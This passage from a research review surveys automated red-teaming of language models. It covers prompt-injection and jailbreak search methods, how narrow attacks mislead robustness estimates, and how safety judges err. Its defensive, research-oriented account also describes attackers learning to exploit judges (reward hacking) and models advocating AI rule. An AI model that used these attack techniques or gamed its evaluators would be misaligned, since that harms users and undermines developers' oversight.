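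The evidence on language in these studies is weaker. AutoPI succeeded in one travel-booking scenario with an injection written entirely in French, while none of the three rival attackers succeeded by switching languages. This single case shows that the rivals missed at least one failure of this kind, but it isn't enough to estimate how many they missed.

Tests of agents also have gaps. He et al. tested only single sessions, although they note that real injections often enter through emails, documents or stored memory that can influence an agent repeatedly.

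### What a partial test measures

Damianakis and Psounis express the cost of narrowness as an inequality. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of all attack families and $S$ the families that a test includes. Let $R_c(f)$ be the share of scenarios in which model $f$ holds out against the best attacker restricted to family $c$. Then

$$\min_{c \in S} R_c(f) \;\ge\; \min_{c \in \mathcal{C}} R_c(f)$$

A model is only as robust as its resistance to the attack family that works best against it. Testing more families can only lower the measured robustness or leave it unchanged, so a test that omits some families either measures robustness correctly or overestimates it.

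Suppose there are ten families and the developer's attacker knows only the first two. With invented numbers, the share of scenarios in which the model holds out might be:

| | Before repair | After training on families 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Family 1 | 70% | 98% |
| Family 2 | 80% | 99% |
| Families 3 to 9 | at least 85% | at least 85% |
| Family 10 | 40% | 40% |
| **Lowest of the two tested** | 70% | 98% |
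| **Lowest of all ten** | 40% | 40% |

The developer measures an improvement from 70% to 98%, but an attacker who knows family 10 succeeds as often as before. If each of the ten families is equally likely to be the weakest spot, a test of two has only a 20% chance of including it. Even the model's lowest score across all ten overstates its resistance, because a real attacker can switch families between scenarios. If family 1 broke 30% of scenarios before the repair and family 10 broke a different 60%, the model would withstand an attacker who used both in only 10%.

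An attacker that can use any family of attacks may still neglect the most effective one. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. It resisted in only 36% when the attacker had to use a single technique, which disguises injected text as part of the conversation's structure.

### When narrow attacks become training data

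Narrow attacks can also lead to a poor repair. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model acting as an agent. In it, He and colleagues added attacks from RL-Hammer, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, to a training set of fixed injection templates. RL-Hammer earned a reward only when the agent carried out both the injected task and the user's own. The team rewrote the compromised runs as examples of safe behaviour, fine-tuned the agent on them, and tested it on five families of fixed attacks outside the original templates, with 420 cases per family.

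RL-Hammer's attacks clustered on two templates. On InjecAgent, one of the test families, attacks succeeded in 108 cases (25.7%) before defensive training and 129 (30.7%) afterwards. Damianakis and Psounis attribute the rise to the clustered attacks, but because the baseline model had no defensive training, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of RL-Hammer's attacks from that of the fixed templates or the fine-tuning itself. The change is also small and comes from one test family in a pilot experiment.

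Training lowered the average over all five families from 33.3% to 19.6%, but two of the five were the templates on which RL-Hammer's attacks had clustered, so they were largely familiar to the agent. If training had stopped every attack from those two, the average for the other three would have been 32.7%, compared with 32.4% before. The real split was probably less extreme, but the overall average could have fallen without any improvement on unfamiliar attacks. A search that could adapt to the trained agent still succeeded in 40% of the vulnerable cases chosen for it, down from 57.5%. The agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks after training, 49.5% instead of 61.9%.

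He and colleagues also trained a new defender on the attacks from each stage of an RL-Hammer run. As the attacks became more similar to known strategies, the success rate of an unseen attack family against these defenders rose from 20% to 25%. This change is small too, but it suggests that running the same search for longer can produce worse training data.

Large developers have met a similar problem. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic reported that training Claude Opus 5.5 to recognise prompt injections in tool output left early versions more likely to obey instructions hidden in text users pasted.

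### What a narrow attack still proves

A narrow attack's successes are still real. The inequality supports relying on them, because a model that does badly against two families does at least as badly against all ten. Repeated successes with the same attack may also point to a serious weakness, since malicious users repeat what works too. A developer who wants to know whether an agent is easy to hijack learns more from Climbing the Hill, which broke 84.1% of scenarios, than from AutoPI's sweep. Trying a broad range of attacks also added little against the much more robust Claude Haiku 5.5, where the sweep broke 6 of 97 scenarios and Climbing the Hill and PIMiner broke 5 each.

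Stopping a narrow attack is weak evidence that a repair has worked, because a developer can block a repeated attack without fixing much else. Perez and colleagues suggested blocking certain phrases as one way to improve their chatbot. A filter on the word "invisible" would have stopped 78% of the questions from their attacker trained with reinforcement learning, but it would have done little about the discriminatory jokes and insults they also found.

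## Methods that search for variety as well as success

An attacker trained only to succeed tends to repeat itself, so a developer who wants varied attacks has to build variety into the search. Researchers published five basic ways of doing this in 2024 and tested them on models that are now obsolete. Two methods from 2026 search for a category of ordinary questions or the program that writes the attacks, rather than for a single prompt. OpenAI's GPT-Red instead gets variety by training against many defenders.

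### A bonus for novelty

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, kept the reinforcement learning of Perez and colleagues and changed the reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[R(y) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)\Big]$$

The attacker $\pi$ writes a prompt $x$, the defender replies with $y$, and $R(y)$ is a classifier's estimate of how likely the reply is to be toxic. The second term penalizes drift from the untrained attacker $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, like the penalty Perez and colleagues used. The third term rewards randomness by giving less likely prompts a higher score.

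The novelty rewards $B_i$ fall as $x$ becomes more similar to the attacker's earlier prompts, so a successful attack earns less each time the attacker repeats it. One reward measures similarity by counting shared runs of words, and the other by adding up the cosine similarity between the embedding of $x$ and those of earlier prompts. Cosine similarity is 1 for embeddings that point the same way and near 0 for unrelated ones. Randomness without these rewards helped only slightly.

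Against Dolly-7B, an open model with little safety training, this attacker drew more toxic replies and used more varied prompts than one rewarded for success alone. It also found 196 prompts that drew replies classified as toxic from Llama 2, which had scored 0% on an earlier toxicity test. But some of the published examples look like false alarms. In one, Llama 2 replied that college football was not a real activity, and the classifier gave this a 51% chance of being toxic. A novelty bonus also rewards an attacker for finding new classifier mistakes.

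The weights $\lambda$ need tuning, because too large a bonus favors novelty over success. *DiveR-CT* (2024), which proposes a competing method, reports that rewards based on the meaning of past prompts encourage variety at first but work less well as training continues.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to write the prompts with the highest reward. In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024), Lee, Kim and colleagues instead used a GFlowNet (generative flow network), which learns to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. If three attacks have rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, a perfect GFlowNet writes them 45%, 40% and 15% of the time, whereas a perfect reward maximiser writes only the first.

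The reward combines success with natural wording:

$$R(x) = \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_y\big[\log p(\text{toxic}\mid x,y)\big]\Big)\cdot p_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma}$$

A smaller $\beta$ strengthens the preference for successful attacks, and a smaller $\gamma$ the preference for prompts that an ordinary language model finds likely. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \big(\log Z + \log p_\theta(x) - \log R(x)\big)^2$$

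which is zero when $p_\theta(x) = R(x)/Z$. Here $Z$ is the total reward of all possible prompts. Nobody can compute it, so the attacker has to learn an estimate.

This method alone worked poorly on safety-trained models, and only 12% of its prompts succeeded against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model. Lee and colleagues therefore saved the prompts from training that scored well on both success and naturalness, then fine-tuned the original attacker to imitate them, weighting each prompt equally. This raised the success rate to 85%. An attacker trained only for success reached 98%, but its prompts were almost identical and failed completely on nine of ten other models. The GFlowNet's prompts worked on all ten, at rates from 23% to 77%. An attacker with a novelty bonus found no prompts that worked on Gemma.

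*DiveR-CT* criticises GFlowNets for giving the attacker no incentive to look for new kinds of attack. The attacker can match its probabilities to the rewards it has seen without finding others. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, locate another problem in the estimate of $Z$, which can make training unstable and cause mode collapse. They compare two prompts at a time, so that $Z$ cancels:

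$$\mathcal{L}(x_1,x_2) = \Big[\log\frac{\pi(x_1)}{\pi(x_2)} - \log\frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\Big]^2$$

If one prompt has twice the reward of another, the attacker should write it twice as often. The method also ignores pairs with nearly equal rewards, where the difference may be noise, and gives no reward to gibberish. Against Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a very small model, it raised the number of distinct successful attacks from 18 to 134, with a success rate of about 93% in both cases. Much of the gain came from the gibberish filter. With the filter, even training with the older loss produced 67 distinct attacks, compared with 14 when the reward used $p_{\text{ref}}$ to keep prompts natural.

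### An archive with a cell for each combination

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) stores attacks in a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles, and each cell holds the best prompt found so far. This is a form of quality-diversity search, which looks for the best solution of each kind rather than the best overall.

A grid of three risks and three styles shows how it works. The invented numbers are a classifier's estimates that the defender's answer to the stored prompt is unsafe:

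| | Role play | Misspellings | Appeal to authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Cybercrime | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Violence | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

One round goes as follows:

1. The program picks a stored prompt at random, say the one for fraud and role play.
2. It picks a different cell to improve, favouring low scores, say cybercrime and misspellings.
3. A language model changes the prompt's subject to cybercrime, then its style to misspellings. The program discards the result if it is still too similar to the original.
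4. The defender answers the new prompt, and a judge compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the target cell. The prompt that drew the less safe answer gets the cell.

If the new prompt replaces the old one, the cell's score might rise from 0.1 to 0.6, and the fraud prompt stays in its own cell. Role-play prompts about fraud can occupy only one of the nine cells, however many good ones the search finds.

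After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 stored prompts worked on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% on Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The search did worse when it wrote prompts from scratch or modified them only within their own cells, so an attack that works in one category can help find attacks in others.

The grid's designers decide what counts as variety. The example has no row for sycophancy and no column for attacks spread over several turns, so the search could fill all nine cells without testing either. Adding rows helps only with failures that someone has already thought of.

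A filled cell may not contain a prompt in the style on its label, because the program files each prompt under the combination it requested without checking the style of the result. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) examined the successful prompts from a Rainbow-style search and found that their most frequent keywords mainly reflected a single style, historical scenarios. Writing prompts from the viewpoint of expert red-teamers instead produced more varied prompts and raised the success rate by about 45%, to 16%.

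### Goals first, then new ways to reach them

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) separates what an attack should achieve from how it achieves it. A language model first writes thousands of goals, each with a yes-or-no question for a judge, such as whether the answer urges daily exercise. Having a question for each goal makes prompt injections easier to search for, because no general classifier can tell whether a model has followed an instruction that the user didn't want.

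The attacker then receives a goal and makes several attempts in a row, seeing its earlier ones each time. The reward is a product:

$$R = R_{\text{success}} \times R_{\text{example}} \times R_{\text{div}} \times R_{\text{length}}$$

Multiplying the reward terms discourages the attacker from neglecting any one aim. $R_{\text{example}}$ applies to the first attempt and keeps it close to a sample attack for the same goal. $R_{\text{div}}$ rewards later attempts for differing from earlier ones, and $R_{\text{length}}$ stops the attacker from making them differ by adding filler.

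Differences in topic can hide a shared strategy. Beutel and colleagues give the example of two prompts that both request a satirical opinion piece but concern different crimes. Suppose their embeddings are $(1, 0, 0.5)$ and $(0, 1, 0.5)$, where the first two numbers represent the topic and the third the strategy. Their cosine similarity is $0.25/1.25 = 0.2$, so they look quite different. Without the topic, both become $(0, 0, 0.5)$ and their similarity is 1. Real embeddings don't separate so neatly, but the method does something similar. It finds the directions in which the goals vary, removes them from each attack's embedding to leave $\phi_{\text{style}}$, and computes

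$$R_{\text{div}} = 1 - \max_{t<T}\, \operatorname{sim}\big(\phi_{\text{style}}(p_t),\, \phi_{\text{style}}(p_T)\big)$$

where $p_T$ is the new attack and $p_t$ an earlier one. The results for jailbreaks of GPT-4 Turbo were:

| Attacker | Successful attacks | Overall variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, given one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
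| With a novelty bonus | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Given goals, one attempt | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Given goals, rewarded for new styles | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The novelty bonus raised the variety scores, but Beutel and colleagues found its attacks "fairly uniform to the human eye". Their own method also lost much of its initial variety. For jailbreaks, half of the success reward came from a general moderation score, and the attackers mostly optimized for that score instead of their goals. Judged by the goals' own criteria, the attackers trained over several attempts succeeded only 3% of the time. This problem did not arise with prompt injections, where the goal was the only measure of success. The version rewarded for new styles succeeded in 35% of prompt injections, compared with 2% for the untrained attacker.

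### Tactics from real conversations

Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WildTeaming at Scale*, collected tactics from people who had tried to jailbreak chatbots without being asked to. They took 16,854 adversarial prompts from two public collections of conversations and read about 200 of them to identify 35 tactics. GPT-4 then found 105,438 uses of tactics in the whole set, and the team grouped these uses by meaning into 5,688 clusters. To generate an attack, the method picks several tactics at random and has a language model apply them together to a harmful request. Two filters remove prompts that have drifted off topic or become harmless.

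Older methods found a single working attack per request as easily as WildTeaming did. On GPT-4, WildTeaming succeeded on 80% of requests and PAIR on 79%. To measure variety, Jiang and colleagues gave each method 30 tries per request. They calculated the share of requests for which it found at least one distinct attack, at least two, and so on up to five, then averaged the five shares. WildTeaming scored 60% and PAIR 45%. A method that always found exactly one attack would score 20%. AutoDAN, which evolves human-written templates, scored 19% to 20% on the open models tested.

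Real conversations contain strategies that researchers had overlooked, such as opening with a content warning, but relying on them limits the search to what users had already tried, mostly with older models.

### Searching for categories of ordinary questions

Most of these methods look for hostile prompts. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme, look for failures that ordinary users might trigger. They search over descriptions of questions, such as questions in Chinese about family roles. One model, trained on 1.4 million public queries, proposes categories, and another writes realistic questions within each. The defender answers 16 of them, and a scoring model rates how badly each answer $y_i$ violates a given principle. The category's score is the average:

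$$R_{\text{mean}}(c) = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16} r(x_i, y_i)$$

Rahn and colleagues tested two ways of raising this score. Category-Level RL trains the model that proposes categories but not the model that writes the questions, so the questions stay natural. Query-Category Iteration trains neither model. It keeps the five worst exchanges found so far, has a language model describe what their questions have in common, tests new questions based on parts of that description, and repeats the process. A filter can exclude questions that openly ask for bad behaviour.

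With 102,400 questions per search, both methods beat random sampling in every setting. For the principle that an assistant should not advocate AI supremacy, the best category for Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.9 with random sampling, 11.7 with Category-Level RL and 10.9 with Query-Category Iteration. These scores have no fixed unit, so they show which search did better but not how often the model failed. The searches also found that Llama often predicted AI would rule humanity when asked in Chinese for a long-range timeline of future technology, and that GPT-4.1-Mini recommended improvised weapons when asked for a list of prison survival tools.

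Each finding covers many possible questions, so it is more useful than a single odd prompt. But the search still maximises success, and it looks for the single worst category under each of 12 principles chosen in advance. Query-Category Iteration settled so quickly near its starting point that the team ran 15 separate searches each time.

### Rewriting the attack program

All of these methods run on a program that people wrote. In *AUTORISE* (2026), Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri of Microsoft let a coding agent rewrite that program. The agent reads the results of the last run, forms a hypothesis about them, and edits the code. The new version runs for five minutes, and the system keeps it only if it scores higher on

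$$S = 0.6\,r_{\text{success}} + 0.1\,d_{\text{diversity}} + 0.1\,n_{\text{novelty}} + 0.1\,c_{\text{category}} + 0.1\,c_{\text{target}}$$

The last four terms measure the average embedding distance between attacks, the share of attacks unlike any in the previous three runs, the share of harm categories with at least three successful attacks, and the share of target models broken at least once.

In a test on GPT-4.1, Gautam and colleagues restricted what the agent could change. Late in the run, an agent that could adjust only numerical settings averaged 46% success. One that could also add templates reached 64%, and one that could change anything reached 79%. Each new template raised the novelty score for only one or two cycles, and diversity levelled off at about 0.40 however many templates the agent added.

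In a larger run against four models, the agent produced prompts that succeeded an average of 40% of the time on five models not used in the search, compared with 23% for the best existing collection. Success rates ranged from 88% on GPT-4.1-mini, a close relative of one of the four models used in the search, to 3% on GPT-5.2. Prompts from a second run, against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, averaged 36% on the same five models. The two runs cost $116 in total.

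Neither run stayed varied. In the first, 90% of the successful attacks came from three techniques supplied at the start, and in the second, 97% came from two. The scoring formula helps explain this. Raising the success rate by ten percentage points adds 0.06 to $S$, as much as raising the average embedding distance by 0.6, which is hardly possible in practice.

### Measuring variety

The usual measures of variety can disagree badly. When Jiang and colleagues attacked Vicuna, the successful attacks from WildTeaming and PAIR had almost the same average similarity, 0.527 and 0.530, but WildTeaming's contained 55 distinct tactics and PAIR's contained 27. AutoDAN's attacks were nearly identical to one another, with an average similarity of 0.969, but contained 36 tactics, more than PAIR's. Embedding distance mostly reflects a text's topic. A count of tactics depends on how finely someone divides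 them, and a single long template can contain many.

Failed attacks can also inflate a variety score. In the tests by Beutel and colleagues, the untrained attacker had the highest variety but almost never succeeded. Kwon and colleagues avoid this problem by counting clusters of successful attacks only, grouping attacks whose similarity exceeds a chosen threshold. The number of clusters depends on that threshold, and for their own method it rises steeply when the threshold is high.

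The number of clusters also depends on how many attacks succeed. Out of 1,024 attempts, Stable-GFlowNet succeeded about 948 times, and those successes fell into 134 clusters. Jailbreak-R1, a larger attacker that was not trained on this defender, succeeded only about 75 times, but nearly every success formed its own cluster. A developer who could make more attempts might find a greater number of distinct attacks with Jailbreak-R1.

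### Training on varied attacks

For a developer, the practical test of variety is whether training on the attacks also stops others. Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the same small Qwen model to refuse the attacks from each method, along with a shared set of safety examples, and measured how often each attacker still succeeded:

| Attacker | Before repair | Trained on GFlowNet attacks | Trained on Rainbow Teaming attacks | Trained on Stable-GFlowNet attacks |
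|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 4.7% | 64.1% | 0.03% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1% | 0.3% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 22.5% | 83.2% | 0.8% |

Training on Rainbow Teaming's attacks nearly eliminated them but did little against Stable-GFlowNet's. One would not have predicted this from cluster counts, because Rainbow Teaming had found 33 clusters and the older GFlowNet only 18. The two GFlowNet methods start from the same attacker model and may produce similar prompts, which would give each an advantage in defending against the other. The comparison also doesn't measure over-refusal.

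Lee and colleagues ran a similar test on Gemma-2b-it, using 1,024 prompts from each method. The copy trained on their GFlowNet attacks resisted the other reinforcement-learning attackers best, and its scores on six general benchmarks changed little. Copies trained on those attackers' prompts remained vulnerable to the GFlowNet. But two of the rival attackers were easy to resist, because one produced nearly the same prompt every time and the other had found no working attacks.

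Samvelyan and colleagues report that training on prompts generated by Rainbow Teaming made models more resistant to unseen attacks and to new rounds of the same search, without making them less capable or helpful. The new rounds are a harder test than replaying old prompts because the search can adapt to the repaired model.

Jiang and colleagues used their tactics to build a training set of 262,000 prompts and answers. The set includes harmless requests that look like direct harmful requests or jailbreaks, to limit over-refusal. Training on direct harmful requests improved resistance to jailbreaks, and vice versa, but training on both worked best.

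## Judging what counts as a failure

The judge's verdicts serve as the attacker's reward during the search, so the attacker learns to draw out whatever the judge flags. The same verdicts determine the defender's training data during the repair, so the defender learns to avoid those responses. Systematic mistakes by the judge can therefore skew the training of both models.

### Four kinds of judge

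A programmatic check applies a fixed rule. In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) describe attacks on the safeguards of financial-services models at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. They detect a leaked prompt by checking whether the answer shares a run of eight words with the secret text. Such checks take little compute and are consistent. They also suit many prompt injections, because a program can check, for example, whether an agent sent a file. They work badly for open-ended answers. The crudest one, keyword matching, counts an answer as a failure if it contains no stock refusal phrase.

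A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to give each answer a label or score. A language model can instead judge answers against a written rubric, which a developer can change without retraining the model. Human ratings are usually the standard for checking the other three methods, but they are slow and expensive to collect. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, spent their whole labelling budget of $2,500 on 1,361 answers, each rated by several people.

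### Refusing and giving useful help

Souly and colleagues wanted to measure how much an answer would help someone with a harmful aim. Their rubric-based judge, StrongREJECT, computes

$$\text{score} = (1-r)\cdot\frac{s+c}{2}$$

Here $r$ is 1 if the model refuses and 0 otherwise. The judge rates the answer from 1 to 5 on specificity ($s$) and convincingness ($c$), then rescales both ratings to between 0 and 1. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores $(0.75+0.5)/2 = 0.625$. A refusal scores 0, and so does a compliant answer rated 1 on both.

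The team compared nine automated judges with the median human rating, also on a scale from 0 to 1. Five of them did as follows:

| Judge | Average bias | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | +0.48 | 0.58 |
| PAIR's judge | +0.15 | 0.21 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.16 | 0.20 |
| HarmBench's classifier | +0.01 | 0.09 |
| StrongREJECT's rubric | +0.01 | 0.08 |

Keyword matching does so badly partly because jailbreaks often make answers worse. Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model without safety training that would have complied anyway. The jailbreaks that overcame the most refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers less useful and to lower GPT-4o's score on ordinary exam questions.

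The choice of judge can greatly change how attacks rank. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three open-weight models. One attack translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to keyword matching, 62.7% according to a classifier, and 2.7% according to a language model using StrongREJECT's rubric. It ranked first under the first two judges and last under the third. In 31 of the 50 Vicuna answers that the team reviewed, the model had only translated the request back into English.

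The rubric was sometimes more lenient than the classifier. For an attack based on nested fiction, the classifier gave a success rate of 0% and the rubric gave 37.3%. Without human labels for those answers, nobody can tell which rate is more accurate.

### When real failures are rare

Even an accurate judge can produce a bad training set. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 conversations, of which 1% are real failures. The judge catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

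| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 real failures | 90 | 10 |
| 9,900 harmless conversations | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged conversations, or 15%, are real failures. If the developer writes a refusal for each flagged conversation, 85% of the examples will teach the model to refuse where its original answer was fine. The model will then probably refuse too often, especially on requests that resemble the false alarms. The 10 missed failures also do harm if the developer uses unflagged conversations as examples of good behaviour. For 90% of the flagged conversations to be real failures, the judge could wrongly flag only about 0.1% of harmless ones.

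Real judges can be worse than this invented one. *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a defence for models that take audio, compares a language-model judge with human labels on 500 answers. The judge agreed with the human labels 90.8% of the time. It missed only 3 of 186 unsafe answers but flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, often because of their topic. At the same error rates, in 10,000 conversations with 1% real failures, it would flag about 98 real failures and 1,356 safe conversations.

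The same arithmetic applies to a search that tries many inputs and keeps whatever the judge flags. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) ran five attacks on four open-weight models and used a version of StrongREJECT to select suspicious answers. People labelled 6,642 of these answers and found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. They counted even incorrect instructions as harmful if the model was trying to comply, so technical mistakes do not explain the false alarms. This judge had shown almost no bias in the tests by Souly and colleagues, but those tests were not limited to answers it had flagged.

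The researchers also tested four other judges on a balanced subset of the flagged answers, and their accuracy was close to chance. This makes the judges look worse than they are in general, because the first judge had already removed the easy refusals, but it shows that adding a second judge may not help much. If two judges with the error rates in the invented example made independent mistakes, requiring both to agree would leave 81 true findings and about 25 false ones. In practice, the judges often failed on the same answers, and sometimes nearly all of them did.

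Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 small variations of a prompt, had the highest measured success rate in one comparison. It had the lowest after the researchers corrected each attack's rate by multiplying it by the share of flags that were correct.

### Attackers that exploit the judge

An attacker trained by reinforcement learning can go further and learn to produce false alarms. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied how this begins, using judges that check answers to maths problems. Some of these judges accept a lone opening bracket as a correct answer. If a model writes $N$ answers per training step, produces a particular worthless answer with probability $p$, and the judge accepts it with probability $f$, the expected number of false rewards per step is

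$$N \cdot p \cdot f$$

With 256 answers per step, a pattern that the model produces 3% of the time and the judge wrongly accepts 60% of the time earns about 4.6 false rewards per step. In all 12 main runs where a model learned to exploit the judge, it first exploited the pattern with the highest product of these two rates. The pattern the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only six of those runs. A developer therefore needs to check both what the judge wrongly accepts and how often the model being trained produces it.

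Lyu and colleagues had planted the patterns by fine-tuning, because the original model almost never produced them. Their results can be used to predict which loophole a model finds first, but not how often models find one unaided. The exploitation happened only on hard problems, where genuine successes were scarce. GRPO's weighting helps explain this, because a lone reward in a group of 16 attempts gets a weight of almost 4, compared with about 1 for each reward when half the attempts succeed. An attacker facing a well-defended model may also have few genuine successes, so false wins could matter more as the repair progresses, though nobody in this study tested that with safety judges.

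Liu and colleagues found false wins in attacker training itself. One of the researchers reviewed 274 attacks that Claude Opus 4.8 had judged successful, but whose accompanying explanations looked doubtful, and concluded that none had achieved its goal. For instance, the attacker might have got credit for making the model break one rule when the model had actually broken another. The team chose these cases because they looked suspicious, so they don't show how common such errors are, or that the attacker had learned to cause them. A second judge, Jev, rejected 81% of these false wins but only about a third of the successes Opus credited across the wider data, so its disagreements with Opus did seem to pick out errors.

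Validity filters remove some false wins before they become rewards. In one of the bank's tasks, the attacker has to get a given piece of personal data past a detector. It could "win" by leaving the data out, so a program first checks that the data is there. The system also excludes empty answers and unreadable verdicts. OpenAI's GPT-Red filters out attacks that already contain the forbidden content or don't resemble a plausible conversation. Varying the judge may also help. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, attackers exploited the reward more often when it came from a single detector than from many different rubrics.

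Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, changed the reward itself. An attacker that rewrites harmful requests can earn easy credit by rewriting away the harm, since the defender will then answer. CHASE's reward is a product:

$$R = S_{\text{bypass}} \times I_{\text{intent}}$$

The first factor, bypass, is the StrongREJECT score of the defender's answer. The second, intent, is a separate judge's score for how fully the answer meets the original request. Suppose a softened request scores 1.0 for bypass and 0.1 for intent, while a faithful one scores 0.5 for both. Multiplying the scores favours the faithful request, 0.25 to 0.10, whereas averaging them would favour the softened one, 0.55 to 0.50.

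The intent judge's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.84 on 100 examples, but the raters were three of the researchers, and two of the three pairs agreed only moderately. Multiplying the two judges' scores also doesn't help when both make the same mistake. CHASE's defender had a 43% lower average StrongREJECT score on five held-out attacks, but StrongREJECT had also guided the training. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using a different judge for the final test where possible, though they did not fully manage this themselves.

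### Repairing the judge as well

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the most important judge is often the reward model, which is trained on human preferences to score answers. If it gives harmful answers high scores, further training can make the main model worse. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a project at Amazon, searches for failures in both models.

An attacker called the Safety Mentor combines a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic into a prompt. It also writes one harmful answer and one safe answer. The main model answers the prompt, and a separate language-model judge rates that answer from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly harmful). The reward model scores the answers too. What happens next depends on which model failed:

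| What failed | What happened | What gets repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | The main model answered safely, but the reward model gave the Mentor's harmful answer a high score | Reward model |
| Main model only | The main model gave a harmful answer, and the reward model scored it low | Main model |
| Both | The main model gave a harmful answer, and the reward model scored it high | Both |

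The search becomes more likely to choose components that have worked before, with a cap so that none dominates. The reward model is repaired first so that it can guide the main model's training. Both repairs include general examples and harmless requests that models tend to refuse.

Liang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-1.7B with a 4-billion-parameter reward model. The share of safe answers rose from 75% to 95% on HarmBench and from 79% to 97% on StrongREJECT's prompts. Training both models on a general safety dataset instead raised the shares to 88% and 94%. Repairing only the main model with ARES's attacks raised them to 86% and 94%, which suggests that repairing the reward model helped, although the amounts of training data differed.

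When the team repeated the search on the repaired system, the discovery rate fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. It is unclear how many of the remaining findings are real. Three security researchers checked 100 of the judge's verdicts from the first search and agreed with all of its "safe" labels and 96% of its "unsafe" ones. But failures were common in that search. With the same error rates, a larger share of the judge's "unsafe" labels would be wrong once most failures were gone. The judge could also distort the repair, since it helps choose the examples for both repairs. Liang and colleagues argue that it can't, because the repaired reward model guides the final training, but this only reduces the risk.

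In *TriPlay-RL*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) keep training the judge, which they call the evaluator, throughout the loop. They update an attacker, a defender and the evaluator in turn, all starting from the same base model. The evaluator sorts the defender's answers into three classes, and the defender earns −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a plain refusal and 1 for safe, useful guidance. To train the evaluator, they have several other models vote on the correct labels for conversations from the loop.

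The evaluator's accuracy depended far more on its size than on this training:

| Evaluator | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 48.2% | 56.2% |
| 8 billion parameters | 54.9% | 64.3% |
| 14 billion parameters | 97.0% | 98.2% |

These figures probably overstate the evaluators' accuracy, because the test set contained only answers on which two labelling methods agreed. The largest attacker's success rate against Qwen3-8B rose from 22% to 68%. After training, attacks from JailbreakBench, a standard test set, succeeded against the largest defender 4.6% of the time, down from 31.5%. The smaller defenders also improved, even though their evaluators were still wrong on more than a third of the test set. Tan and colleagues did not test the loop with a fixed evaluator, so the effect of training the evaluator is unknown. They acknowledge that a closed loop can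 amplify the evaluator's errors.

### Where people disagree about the answer

Some disputed verdicts have no agreed answer, so a better judge would not settle them. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) traces disagreements between annotators to labelling mistakes, ambiguous policies and differing values. A developer can correct mistakes and clarify a policy, but has to choose between values. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people agreed most on prompts that were completely harmful or completely safe. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language-model judges are better at recognising explicit violence than unsafe financial advice.

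Dual-use requests, where the same help could serve a good or a bad purpose, are especially hard to judge. A network administrator and an attacker may both ask for a program that scans a network for open connections. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI, which sells red-teaming services, grades such cases. Graders first score the request without seeing the answer, because a dangerous answer can make an innocent request look malicious. They then score how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm. A working scanner is a medium-severity finding if the user asked to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target.

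*WildSEEK* (2026) tests how models answer people looking for information. Its rubric fails any answer that offers meaningful practical help towards harm, even an incomplete script. If training makes a model replace 100 partial security scripts with general explanations, the developer has repaired 100 failures under this rubric. But if the users were defenders with legitimate requests, Scale's method could count many of the new answers as failures, because it also penalises withholding legitimate help.

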